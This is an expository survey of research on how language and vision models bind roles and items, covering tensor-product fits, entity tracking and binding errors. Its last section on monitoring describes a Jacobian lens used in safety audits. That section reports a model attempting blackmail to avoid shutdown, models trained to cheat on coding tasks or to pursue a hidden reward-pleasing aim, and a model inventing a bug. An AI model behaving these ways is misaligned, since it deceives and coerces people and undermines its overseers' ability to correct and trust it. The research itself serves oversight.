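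The similarity between pointers and how language models bind is weak evidence about whether brains use pointers. A transformer keeps the vectors for every earlier token and can look up any of them unchanged. People who have just heard a long sentence have usually forgotten some of its words, so a brain that used pointers would also have to handle pointers to information it had partly lost.

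## The view that language models bind with tensor products

Binding tags work only when each item has its own vector, so a network that has to pack a whole sentence into one vector needs another code. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, argued that trained networks use tensor products for this, although nobody designs them to.

### How DISCOVER works

The team's method, DISCOVER, imitates a network's vectors with real tensor products and checks whether the network still works with the imitations. Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must record both the letters and their order. The researchers then do the following:

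1. They choose fillers and roles. The fillers are the letters. The roles are a guess about how the network records position, such as counting from the left, from the right or from both ends.
2. They give every letter and every role an adjustable vector of 20 numbers. For each list, they multiply each letter's vector by its role's vector, add up the products, and use a linear map to turn the resulting 400 numbers into 64:

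   imitation = *W*(Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>i</sub>) + *b*

3. They adjust the letter vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the imitations are as close as possible to the encoder's real vectors.
4. They take new lists, give the decoder the imitation in place of the real vector, and count how often it still writes the whole answer correctly.

When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies of the network. Counting from the right alone worked nearly as well, but counting from the left did not, which makes sense for a network that writes the last letter first. Giving every letter the same role, which discards their order, also failed.

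A good fit is informative because the formula allows so few codes. With roles that count from the left, for example, it requires that

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

The two short lists differ only in their first letter, so the subtraction and addition replace Q with V. An arbitrary code need not follow this rule. Having more roles to adjust doesn't guarantee a good fit. When McCoy and colleagues defined a letter's role by its two neighbours, they had 729 roles instead of 21, and the fit was worse in every test.

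They repeated the experiment with two more tasks, copying a list and taking letters alternately from its two ends. They also tried simple feed-forward networks and transformers, including transformers whose decoder could see only one vector. With roles that count from both ends, average accuracy was above 99 per cent for 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3 per cent for the other. As a check, they trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. An unordered list of letters fitted reasonably well, so the method doesn't always find order.

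### The full stop as a summary

A language model produces many vectors for each sentence, and McCoy and colleagues had to decide which to imitate. They guessed that the vector for the full stop summarises the sentence, because it is the first one that can draw on all the words. They checked this at five layers of seven open models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, by training a small separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the small transformer was always right, both with the full stop's vector and with tensor products that used the roles subject, verb and object.

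Sentences with more varied grammar gave two surprising results. Roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop seems to store mainly the sequence of words. The small transformer also reconstructed more sentences from the imitations than from the real vectors it had been trained on (96 per cent against 71 per cent at the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI).

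McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model uses a noisy version of the code and that the imitation removes the noise. That is plausible, but DISCOVER calculates each imitation from the correct words in the correct positions, so the imitation can restore a word that the model's own vector has lost. The result is good evidence that the small transformer relies on something like a tensor product, but it doesn't show how faithfully the language model stores the sentence.

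### Replacing the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b

The small transformer can't show whether the language model itself uses the code. For that, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b and let the model answer. They gave it six tasks:

- work out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choose the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predict the output of a short Python program
- turn an active sentence into a passive one
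- put a past-tense sentence into the present tense
- turn a statement into a yes/no question

They kept the model's own vectors for the instructions and worked examples, which were the same every time, and replaced the vector of every later token at all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, such as "second letter of the list y", the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks, with the largest gap on arithmetic.

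In the best fits, each token's vector held information about that token and all the tokens before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would contain "spy" in a role that means roughly "the subject noun, as seen from the object noun". Fits in which each vector contained only its own token did worse. The best fits required many roles, as many as 3,771 in the Python task. Each role vector had only 50 numbers, so the roles could not all be linearly independent.

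### Moving "clever"

If the formula is right, it also shows how to edit a sentence inside the model. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", a researcher would calculate

new vector = old vector − code(clever, describing the subject) + code(clever, describing the object)

The model should then behave as if it had read the second sentence. When McCoy and colleagues moved adjectives in this way in the present-tense task, the model gave the intended answer 98 per cent of the time. Moving a relative clause worked 96 per cent of the time, even though one of its verbs sometimes had to change from singular to plural. Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, the average success rate was 90 per cent.

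These edits changed the vectors of all the tokens that should contain information about the moved word. Changing only the word's own vector was usually enough to replace one word with another, but was much less effective for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS-20b seems to store a word's identity mostly in the word's own vector and its role across the vectors of several tokens.

An edit that moves "clever" might just change its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with the word "popular" in two sentences:

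- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, attaching "popular" to the librarian instead moves it from fifth place to eighth. The grammatical change differs, because the librarian is the object of the first sentence but only part of a phrase about the tutor in the second. Each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other, whereas either edit would have worked on either sentence if the model recorded only word order. The results were less clear-cut when the sentences contained relative clauses. In the worst case, the wrong edits worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time, so word order probably still plays some part.

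These edits are the best evidence that the model uses the roles, because they change its answers in specific ways the researchers predicted. The edits don't show how the model creates the code. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to biologists who describe a feather without studying how it grows.

### Pairs left out of the fit

DISCOVER might fit a network well even if the network uses a conjunctive code, because DISCOVER has enough parameters to learn unrelated vectors for "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object". When McCoy and colleagues built a network with a separate random vector for every pairing of a letter and a position, DISCOVER fitted it well.

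To rule this out, they left some pairs out of the fit. For example, they fitted DISCOVER to lists that never had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If the network used unrelated vectors for each pair, the fit would contain no information about the new pair. The best strategy would then be to put the familiar letters in their places and distribute the rest at random, which succeeds one time in *n*! for *n* new pairs, or one in six for three.

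DISCOVER failed completely on new pairs in the network with random vectors. In all seven language models it did far better than chance, except sometimes at the first layer. It also passed the test in GPT-OSS-20b on every task except arithmetic. In a preliminary arithmetic test with two new pairs, it was right 43 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Much of this success depended on a penalty on using more dimensions than the fit needed. In preliminary tests on three of the language models, accuracy on new pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. The penalty can only help the fit find a pattern that the model's vectors already contain, rather than create one, and the researchers set its strength using different pairs from those in the final test.

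The pairs were new to DISCOVER, but may have appeared many times in the language models' training data. So the test shows that the models represent different pairs consistently, but not that they can handle a new one. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop consistent codes only for combinations in its training data. Such a network would have the structured representations that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, but would still lack full systematicity.

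### One code behind four tools

Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products explain why four tools for studying a model's vectors work. They fitted tensor products to models' vectors for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They measured each fit by R², the share of the variation in the vectors that it explains. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector for uses such as search, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for three language models.

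They then showed how to build each tool directly from the fitted code. The linear probe is the clearest case, because it amounts to unbinding. In the earlier example with overlapping roles, the matrix for "cat chases dog" was [1 0; 0.6 0.8]. Suppose that a model stores this matrix by doubling each number and adding 1, so its vector is *h* = (3, 1, 2.2, 2.6). A researcher can find the subject in three steps:

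1. Undo the model's map. Subtracting 1 from each number and halving the result gives [1 0; 0.6 0.8] again.
2. Unbind the subject. Multiplying each row by the unbinding vector (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0).
3. Compare the result with every known filler. Its product with cat, (1, 0), is 1, and its product with dog, (0, 1), is 0. The subject is the cat.

Every step is linear, so the three combine into one formula for each animal:

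score for cat = 0.5*h*<sub>1</sub> − 0.375*h*<sub>2</sub> − 0.125

score for dog = 0.5*h*<sub>3</sub> − 0.375*h*<sub>4</sub> − 0.125

This is a linear probe whose weights come from the code instead of from training. For "dog chases cat" the model's vector is (2.2, 2.6, 3, 1), and the scores are 0 for cat and 1 for dog.

On the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the probe that Zhang and McCoy constructed for subjects was right every time, and an ordinary trained probe was right 99.8 per cent of the time. On another model, ModernBERT, the constructed probe was right 90 per cent of the time and the trained one 99 per cent. The two kinds of probe also tend to do poorly in the same cases. In a recurrent network that reverses lists of numbers, the trained probe identified the first number 59 per cent of the time and the constructed probe 57 per cent. The network itself reversed every test list correctly,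 so a linear probe can miss information that a network uses.

The hardest step is inverting the model's map. In the recurrent networks, the map compresses 4,096 numbers into as few as 256, so it has no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse, which they tune on examples whose words they know. They say they have no principled explanation for why it works as well as it does.

The other three tools follow more directly from the formula:

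- **Analogies.** In many models, the vector for "the doctor will see the patient", minus the one for "the doctor will help the student", plus the one for "the lawyer will help the student", is close to the vector for "the lawyer will see the patient". In a tensor product, replacing the doctor with the lawyer changes the code by the same amount in both sentences.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** These networks rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Zhang and McCoy built a dictionary with one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". It reproduced the models' vectors with an average R² of 0.96, slightly below dictionaries learned in training.
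- **Activation patching.** Here a researcher copies a vector from one run of a model into another to see which positions matter. Zhang and McCoy used the code to calculate the difference between the two runs. In three language models, the effects of their patches had a correlation of more than 0.999 with those of ordinary patches.

These three results are weaker evidence for tensor products than they look, because they would also hold for a conjunctive code that added up an unrelated vector for each pair. With such a code, the change from "doctor as subject" to "lawyer as subject" would still be the same in every sentence, and the dictionary would need one feature for each pair. Leaving pairs out of the fit is again the better test. When Zhang and McCoy did this with the embedding models, average R² was 0.95 on sentences with new pairs and 0.97 on sentences with familiar ones. A conjunctive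 code would not explain this result.

### Who chooses the roles?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the roles. McCoy and colleagues did this deliberately, to study how a network encodes structure without also having to discover which structure it encodes. An earlier version of DISCOVER could learn the roles. Many role schemes fit poorly, which shows that the choice was not arbitrary. But a good fit doesn't identify the network's own roles, because a more detailed scheme can reproduce a simpler one. For example, roles that specify position from both ends would perfectly fit a network that encodes position only from the left.

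Anyone who uses DISCOVER for oversight has to give it the right role for each word before it can calculate a vector. If the model confuses the deceiver with the deceived, DISCOVER will produce the vector the model should have had, and the overseer would need another method to find out which role the model assigned.

Both studies are also limited by their narrow range of sentences. Zhang and McCoy used a fixed template so that they would know exactly what each vector should contain. McCoy and colleagues used more varied grammar, but a simple program could do all their tasks perfectly. Neither team tested anything like a long email exchange, where the roles may be unclear.

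The fits for language models also leave between 26 and 36 per cent of the variation unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because nobody trained the full stop's vector to represent a sentence. The unexplained part may not affect the model's answers. For one recurrent network, the fit explained only 83 per cent of the variation, yet the decoder was right on every test list. The replacements in GPT-OSS-20b are more reassuring, because the language model itself had to use the imitations. But the unexplained part could still matter in untested tasks.

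McCoy and colleagues regard the imperfect fits as a finding. They think neural networks only approximate symbol systems, as Smolensky proposed in 1988. This would give connectionists a way out of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, since such a network would have usable symbolic structure without merely implementing a symbol system.

### Would another code fit as well?

DISCOVER can't distinguish a full tensor product from several related codes. Plate's convolution, for instance, is a tensor product followed by a particular linear map, which DISCOVER can learn. McCoy and colleagues accept this and defend only the broader idea that networks multiply fillers by roles and add the results.

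However, their formula can also fit binding tags, which involve no multiplication. Suppose an item has the code 3, its tag has the code 5, and the model adds them to get 8. If DISCOVER represents the item as (3, 1) and the tag as (5, 1), their tensor product is [15 3; 5 1]. A linear map can then produce 8 by adding the 3 and the 5 and ignoring the other two numbers. So when a vector contains only one item, a perfect fit doesn't show whether the model multiplied or added. When a vector contains several items, adding tags would lose the information about which tag belongs to which item, so the results for full stops are better evidence of multiplication. A language model could well use tags on individual words and something closer to a tensor product in its summaries.

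In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found a similar structure but drew a more cautious conclusion. They studied a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that ordinary linear probes can read the state of all 64 squares from the model's vectors, using a separate direction for each combination of a square and its contents. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with one vector for each square and one for each of the three possible contents (empty, own piece or opponent's piece). This probe was 99 per cent accurate with little more than half as many adjustable numbers as the linear probes. Ordinary compression of the linear probes to the same size gave only 85 per cent accuracy, so compression alone does not explain the new probe's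 performance.

The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, with row and column distances explaining 54 per cent of the variation in how similar the vectors were. But the figure was still 24 per cent when Lee and colleagues replaced the transformer's vectors with sums of random ones, so part of the pattern came from the probe and from the kinds of positions that occur in Othello. Edits based on the new probe changed the transformer's predicted moves as intended, but so did edits based on the old linear probes. Lee and colleagues therefore do not claim that the transformer itself uses tensor products.

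## Do errors grow with the number of things to keep apart?

The number of items is the most useful of the four conditions drawn from human errors for comparing views of how language models handle binding. A model with no bindings should struggle even with two items. A model that uses tags or tensor products should manage two easily but make more mistakes with twenty, because the tags become harder to tell apart and the products interfere with one another. The other three conditions, similarity, time and familiarity, provide further tests.

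### Tidying up a room

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and models the same kind of short story. In one, Mia puts a pen in a box and finds a coin in a drawer. She moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The task is to say where the coin is. The stories had five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects and four places. People read only the first four levels.

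When people had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87 per cent on the simplest stories to 65 per cent on the hardest ones they read. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no clear difference. Small models also got worse as the stories became more complex. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and by 7 for the 13-billion version. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, made almost no mistakes at any level of complexity.

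This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot bind within a text. But four objects is not many, and a test that a model always passes can't show where its limit is. Drożdż and Heilbron leave the question of where larger models start to fail to future work.

### Three ways to find what Ann loves

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups of items. They studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They had ten tasks, and ran all ten on two of the models. Their method is easiest to see with four people and two texts:

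| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the vector at the end of the second text and copied it into the same place in the original. They did this at a layer where the model has worked out where to look but has not yet fetched the answer. The answer it then gives reveals what the vector contained:

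- "Jam" means that it contained a position. Ann came second in the second text, and the second item in the original is jam. This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann, since Ann loves ale in the original. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself. This is the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea" means that the copied vector had no effect.

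The positional mechanism relies on the order tags that earlier studies found. A transformer needs the reflexive mechanism because it reads from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't include anything about tea, which the model has not reached yet. The model therefore stores a pointer to Tim with the word "tea" and follows it back to answer "Who loves tea?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector is a pointer by copying it from a second text whose answer was "cod", a word that did not appear in the original. The model did not output "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they copied the vector one layer later, the model output "cod", so by then the vector contained the word itself.

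In lists of 20, position decided the answer at the beginning and the end. In the middle it explained only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted were close to the right position, so the tag seems to be blurred rather than missing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the mixture with a formula. If the three mechanisms point to groups *p*, *l* and *r*, the score of group *i* is

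*Y*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>pos</sub> *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*<sub>lex</sub> [*i* = *l*] + *w*<sub>ref</sub> [*i* = *r*]

Here *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the *w*s are weights fitted to the model. The width of the curve, σ, is small at the ends of the list and larger in the middle. If σ is 0.5, the positional term for a group next to the correct one is only 14 per cent as large as it is for the correct group. If σ is 3, it is 95 per cent as large.

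The formula's probabilities were 95 per cent similar to those Gemma 2 2B produced. This figure doesn't measure how often the model was right. A formula using position alone scored 44 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent scored by giving every group the same probability.

A blurred position doesn't have to cause mistakes. The three mechanisms point to different groups only because the researchers made them do so. In an ordinary text they all point to the same group, and in one test Gemma was right 98 per cent of the time before the researchers interfered with it. Still, the blur shows where mistakes would come from. If the tags are points along a line, as Dai and colleagues found, 20 tags have to sit closer together than three, which makes them more similar.

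### Old values that get in the way

Many facts change over time, unlike those in a list of who loves what. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025, not the Wang and Sun who studied the reversal curse) gave models a stream of updates, like a log in which a patient's blood pressure is 120, then 128, then 125. The models had to report the latest value for each of 46 categories, each with between 3 and 400 values.

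Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. This held for every model tested, though larger models declined more slowly. The wrong answers were mostly older values from the same category. With few updates, they came from just before the latest value. As updates increased, they came from much further back, and eventually many were words that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore earlier values hardly helped.

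A transformer doesn't overwrite old values as a computer program does, so 120 and 128 are still there when the model reaches the question. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the resulting interference to the lack of any way to suppress outdated entries selectively. Song and colleagues list such interference among the failures that stem from the architecture and training of language models. But attention can give an outdated entry a weight close to zero if the model learns the right queries and keys. Larger models do better, which suggests that training can at least reduce the problem.

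Accuracy also depended on the order of the updates. It declined gradually when the categories were mixed, but when all the updates for one category came before those for the next, it stayed nearly perfect up to a point and then collapsed. The theories of human binding differ on whether failure should be gradual or sudden. The same models did both here, so the shape of the curve isn't much use for identifying a mechanism.

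### Removing the wrong pill

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how models handle such changes internally. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes and then add, remove or move objects. To test whether CodeLlama-13B keeps track of all the boxes as it reads, they trained probes on its vector at the last word before the answer. Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time on objects in the text, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Probes trained to identify whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

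So the model seems to gather the relevant information about one box when it reaches the question, rather than keeping track of all the boxes as it reads. It combines all the changes at about the same depth instead of applying them one after another in successive layers.

The model removes an object by attaching a tag that makes the object a less likely answer. The tag that affects the answer is tied only to the object and doesn't record which box it was in. This always worked in the original test, where no two boxes contained the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations where it would fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

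| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and then to put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first row is the least convincing example, because a person might also think that the writer had confused the boxes. The second is a clear binding error, and an instance of Jackendoff's problem of 2, because the model has recorded that a pill is gone but not which one. When the researchers erased the tag inside the model, its answer included the missing pill again in about three quarters of these failures.

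This mistake takes only two pills, so a model can fail even with few things to keep apart if its shortcut leaves out the pairing. Llama did much better than CodeLlama, especially on the peach, but it still lost the second pill more than a quarter of the time.

Training can also produce a cleaner solution. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as c = 1, f = 17, a = 42, f + 19 = ?, where the answer is 36. (The numbers start again at 0 after 58.) The first layer marks each number with the name of its variable. The second layer selects the number marked f and passes it to a part of the network that does the addition. That part works the same way whether the sum contains 17 or f.

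Because fetching and adding are separate, the network could handle combinations it had not been trained on, which is a small example of systematicity. It was right 99.6 per cent of the time when a variable appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training, and 99.4 per cent of the time on sums that the researchers had left out of training. These results don't show how well the network keeps many variables apart, since each problem had room for at most six assignments.

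### A green L among red Ls and green Ts

Some of the clearest evidence on similarity comes from models that process images. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave psychologists' tests to GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all of which are now old. The models could always tell whether there was a green circle among red ones, even with 50 red circles. When asked to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90 per cent of the time with five objects and much less often with more. In these tests, adding objects lowered accuracy only when some shared the target's colour and others shared its shape.

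In another test, the models described pictures with 8 to 15 objects. If a picture has a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model can mistakenly report a yellow X. The more sets of three like this a picture contained, the more errors the models made. These errors resemble the illusory conjunctions that Treisman and Schmidt found in people.

The models also counted up to about five objects well, but their accuracy dropped sharply with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were the same. Campbell and colleagues treat this as further evidence of a binding problem. But swapping features between identical objects would change nothing, so this is a different problem from the yellow X. The models more likely had trouble keeping several copies of the same thing apart.

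Later studies looked for the cause inside the models. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that these models bind features with a kind of tag for an object's place in the picture, and traced binding errors to failures of those tags. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B searched for a target, its attention went mainly to objects that shared the target's colour or shape.

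Haputhanthri and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles how people search. They trained one version of the model to answer directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. The training pictures contained at most ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15, the first version's accuracy dropped to zero, while the second still counted well. The second version also attended much less to the lookalikes.

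Having a model write out coordinates before it answers is the nearest equivalent to giving people more time, because each coordinate allows another pass through the model's layers beyond the single pass a direct answer allows. The method needed specially made examples for each task, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that this would be practical for a wide range of tasks.

### Measuring uncertainty about the objects

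Wrong answers don't show whether a model failed to store a binding or failed to use it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure only what is stored. Let *O* be the full list of which objects are in a picture and which are not, and let *Z* be the model's internal vectors. *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone looks at the vectors, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The share of the binding information that the vectors contain is

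β = 1 − *H*(*O* | *Z*) / *H*(*O*)

For example, suppose a picture contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability, so *H*(*O*) is 1 bit. A vector that records the four features but not the pairing leaves the whole bit uncertain, so β is 0. If the vector makes one pairing 90 per cent likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and β is 53 per cent.

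Huang and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty by training probes to identify the objects. They tested a vision network called DINOv2 on pictures that each contained 18 of 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. DINOv2 produces a vector for each patch of the picture and one vector that summarises the whole picture. The summary vector contained 48.5 per cent of the binding information, and the patch vectors together contained 92.2 per cent.

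This fits the idea that bindings survive best when each item keeps its own vector. The amount of binding information the researchers recovered from the summary also depended heavily on the probe they used. A linear probe found only 14 per cent of it, while a probe that could multiply pairs of numbers in the vector found 45 per cent. The simplest tools would therefore miss much of the information about pairings.

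In tests of another network, CLIP, the share fell as Huang and colleagues increased the number of colours and shapes from one to seven, but much more slowly than the number of possible pairings grew. They combined the summary with an average of all the patches, which loses some of the information that separates objects. Language models that take images usually receive all the patches, so they may have more of that information.

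### Length, familiarity or tokens?

A text with more things to track is usually longer, so errors could come from length alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by adding filler sentences to shorter lists until every text was as long as one with 20 groups. The mechanisms behaved much as they had without the filler, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of words. But with 10,000 extra tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the model had almost no positional information about most of the first half of the list.

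The length of the text contributes to errors but can't explain the whole effect. Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100 per cent of the time for two categories and less than 5 per cent of the time for all 46. The model also had to write 46 answers instead of two, which might explain part of the drop. But across 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference, while the maximum length of text a model could accept did not.

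The models were about as accurate on unfamiliar material as on familiar material. When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced ordinary objects with invented words such as "pothlard" or improbable things such as a volcano or happiness, accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, even though the models assigned the stories with invented words a probability at least 10<sup>17</sup> times lower.

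That rules out the idea that models can only track familiar objects, but it's a weak test of whether a familiar pairing competes with the right one, because a volcano is as unlikely in a basket as in a drawer. A stricter test would put the milk in the oven in a story that also mentions a fridge. An experiment by Haputhanthri and colleagues shows why this matters. Models trained to answer directly on pictures with a single target became less accurate when there were several, though this should have made the task easier. The models had apparently learned what the training pictures tended to look like instead of how to search.

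The evidence on tokens is indirect. Ma and colleagues' models had much more trouble reversing facts about people whose names took several tokens. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun made each value longer by joining words together, and with ten words per value, every model was right less than 40 per cent of the time. But a model that gets each word right 90 per cent of the time will get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time, even if it never confuses an old value with a new one. The invented words are evidence against an effect of tokens, because "pothlard" probably takes more tokens than "postcard" and the models tracked both equally well. To settle the question, someone would have to split the same words into tokens in different ways and change nothing else.

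### Where the errors have gone

By 2026, leading models could track simple changes almost perfectly in text but still often failed to track them in video. In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,500 questions about 834 video clips. Some questions required following a ball under moving cups or counting each basketball player's shots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 44 per cent, modestly better than always giving the most common answer. People scored 90.5 per cent, though they were members of the research team answering questions they had not written.

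When the researchers described the events of some simpler clips in words, the models solved the same problems almost perfectly. Slowing down the videos hardly helped. More reasoning didn't help either, and Gemini's score went from 44.4 to 43.9. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about the events but don't see them properly.

That seems right, but part of what they call seeing is binding. They used the models' written reasoning to identify three kinds of mistake in the cup game. A model might misjudge which cups changed places, lose track of which cup hides the ball, or see the swap correctly but fail to update the ball's position. Only the first is purely perceptual.

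*LTM* (2026), a paper on memory for robots, suggests that training can fix errors in updating positions. Its test had six cups, up to five hidden balls and between 5 and 20 swaps. A small model trained only on the final positions got every cup right 2.4 per cent of the time. A model also trained on each swap did so 97.9 per cent of the time, and it recognised individual swaps with 99.78 per cent accuracy. Over a dozen swaps, recognition errors alone would lower accuracy to about 97 per cent, so very few mistakes can have come from updating the positions.

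These results don't show how accurately the newest models track many changing values in text. Developers have released stronger models since Yu and colleagues ran their tests, and the studies with dozens of changing values used models from 2025 or earlier. A model with near-perfect scores on a few cups or boxes could still make mistakes in a log with 46 categories and hundreds of updates.

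## Can a monitor that reads concepts tell who does what?

A model may confuse two patients' readings or plan to deceive someone without its answer showing it, so overseers would like to see what the model is working with before it answers. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in July 2026, comes close to this by listing the words a model is poised to say. But a list containing "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" doesn't show whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

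### How the lens finds words

The lens gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Moving a vector along the direction for "rugby" makes the model more likely to say "rugby", either at that point or later. Gurnee and colleagues find and use these directions as follows:

1. They take the vector at one token and one layer, and calculate how a tiny change in it would affect the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones. The matrix that describes these effects is called the Jacobian.
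2. They average this matrix over the tokens of a thousand texts, which gives one matrix *J* for each layer.
3. To read a vector *h*, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final vector into a score for every token.

In symbols,

scores = *W* norm(*Jh*)

where norm rescales the vector and *W* is the fixed matrix for the last step. The highest-scoring tokens make up the list. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text.

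In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. It wrote only the sentence, but partway through the copying, the list contained "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

Only a few lens directions are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate each vector by a combination of at most about 25 of them. We can call this combination the lens's part of the vector. It never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation, but it has a large effect on what the model says. When they asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then swapped that sport for another in the lens's part, the new sport reached the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time. The same swap in the rest of the vector worked only 5 per cent of the time.

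### One word, several meanings

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens in safety audits. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a company's emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement of the shutdown. It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

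*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses Anthropic invited from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Neel Nanda. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds the listed words persuasive but is more cautious about the blackmail result. Removing the direction for "test" also makes the model less likely to write the word "test", and what a model writes affects what it does next.

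The lens also worked on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began answering an ordinary request for a program that checks credit card numbers, the list included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". The other had a hidden aim of pleasing the programs that scored its answers in training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on its lists even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a version of the model without the aim.

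"Fake" appeared in several audits with a different referent each time. In the blackmail test, it referred to the scenario. When Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results, "fake" and "fraud" referred to someone else's attempt to mislead the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't find a bug in some software and made one up, "fake" referred to the model's own deception. Gurnee and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had the transcripts, not because the lists differed.

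The researchers acknowledge that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present, but not "how they are bound together". Even "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. They think the model may well organise its concepts in ways the lens can't show, and leave that question for future work.

### The doctor and the lawyer

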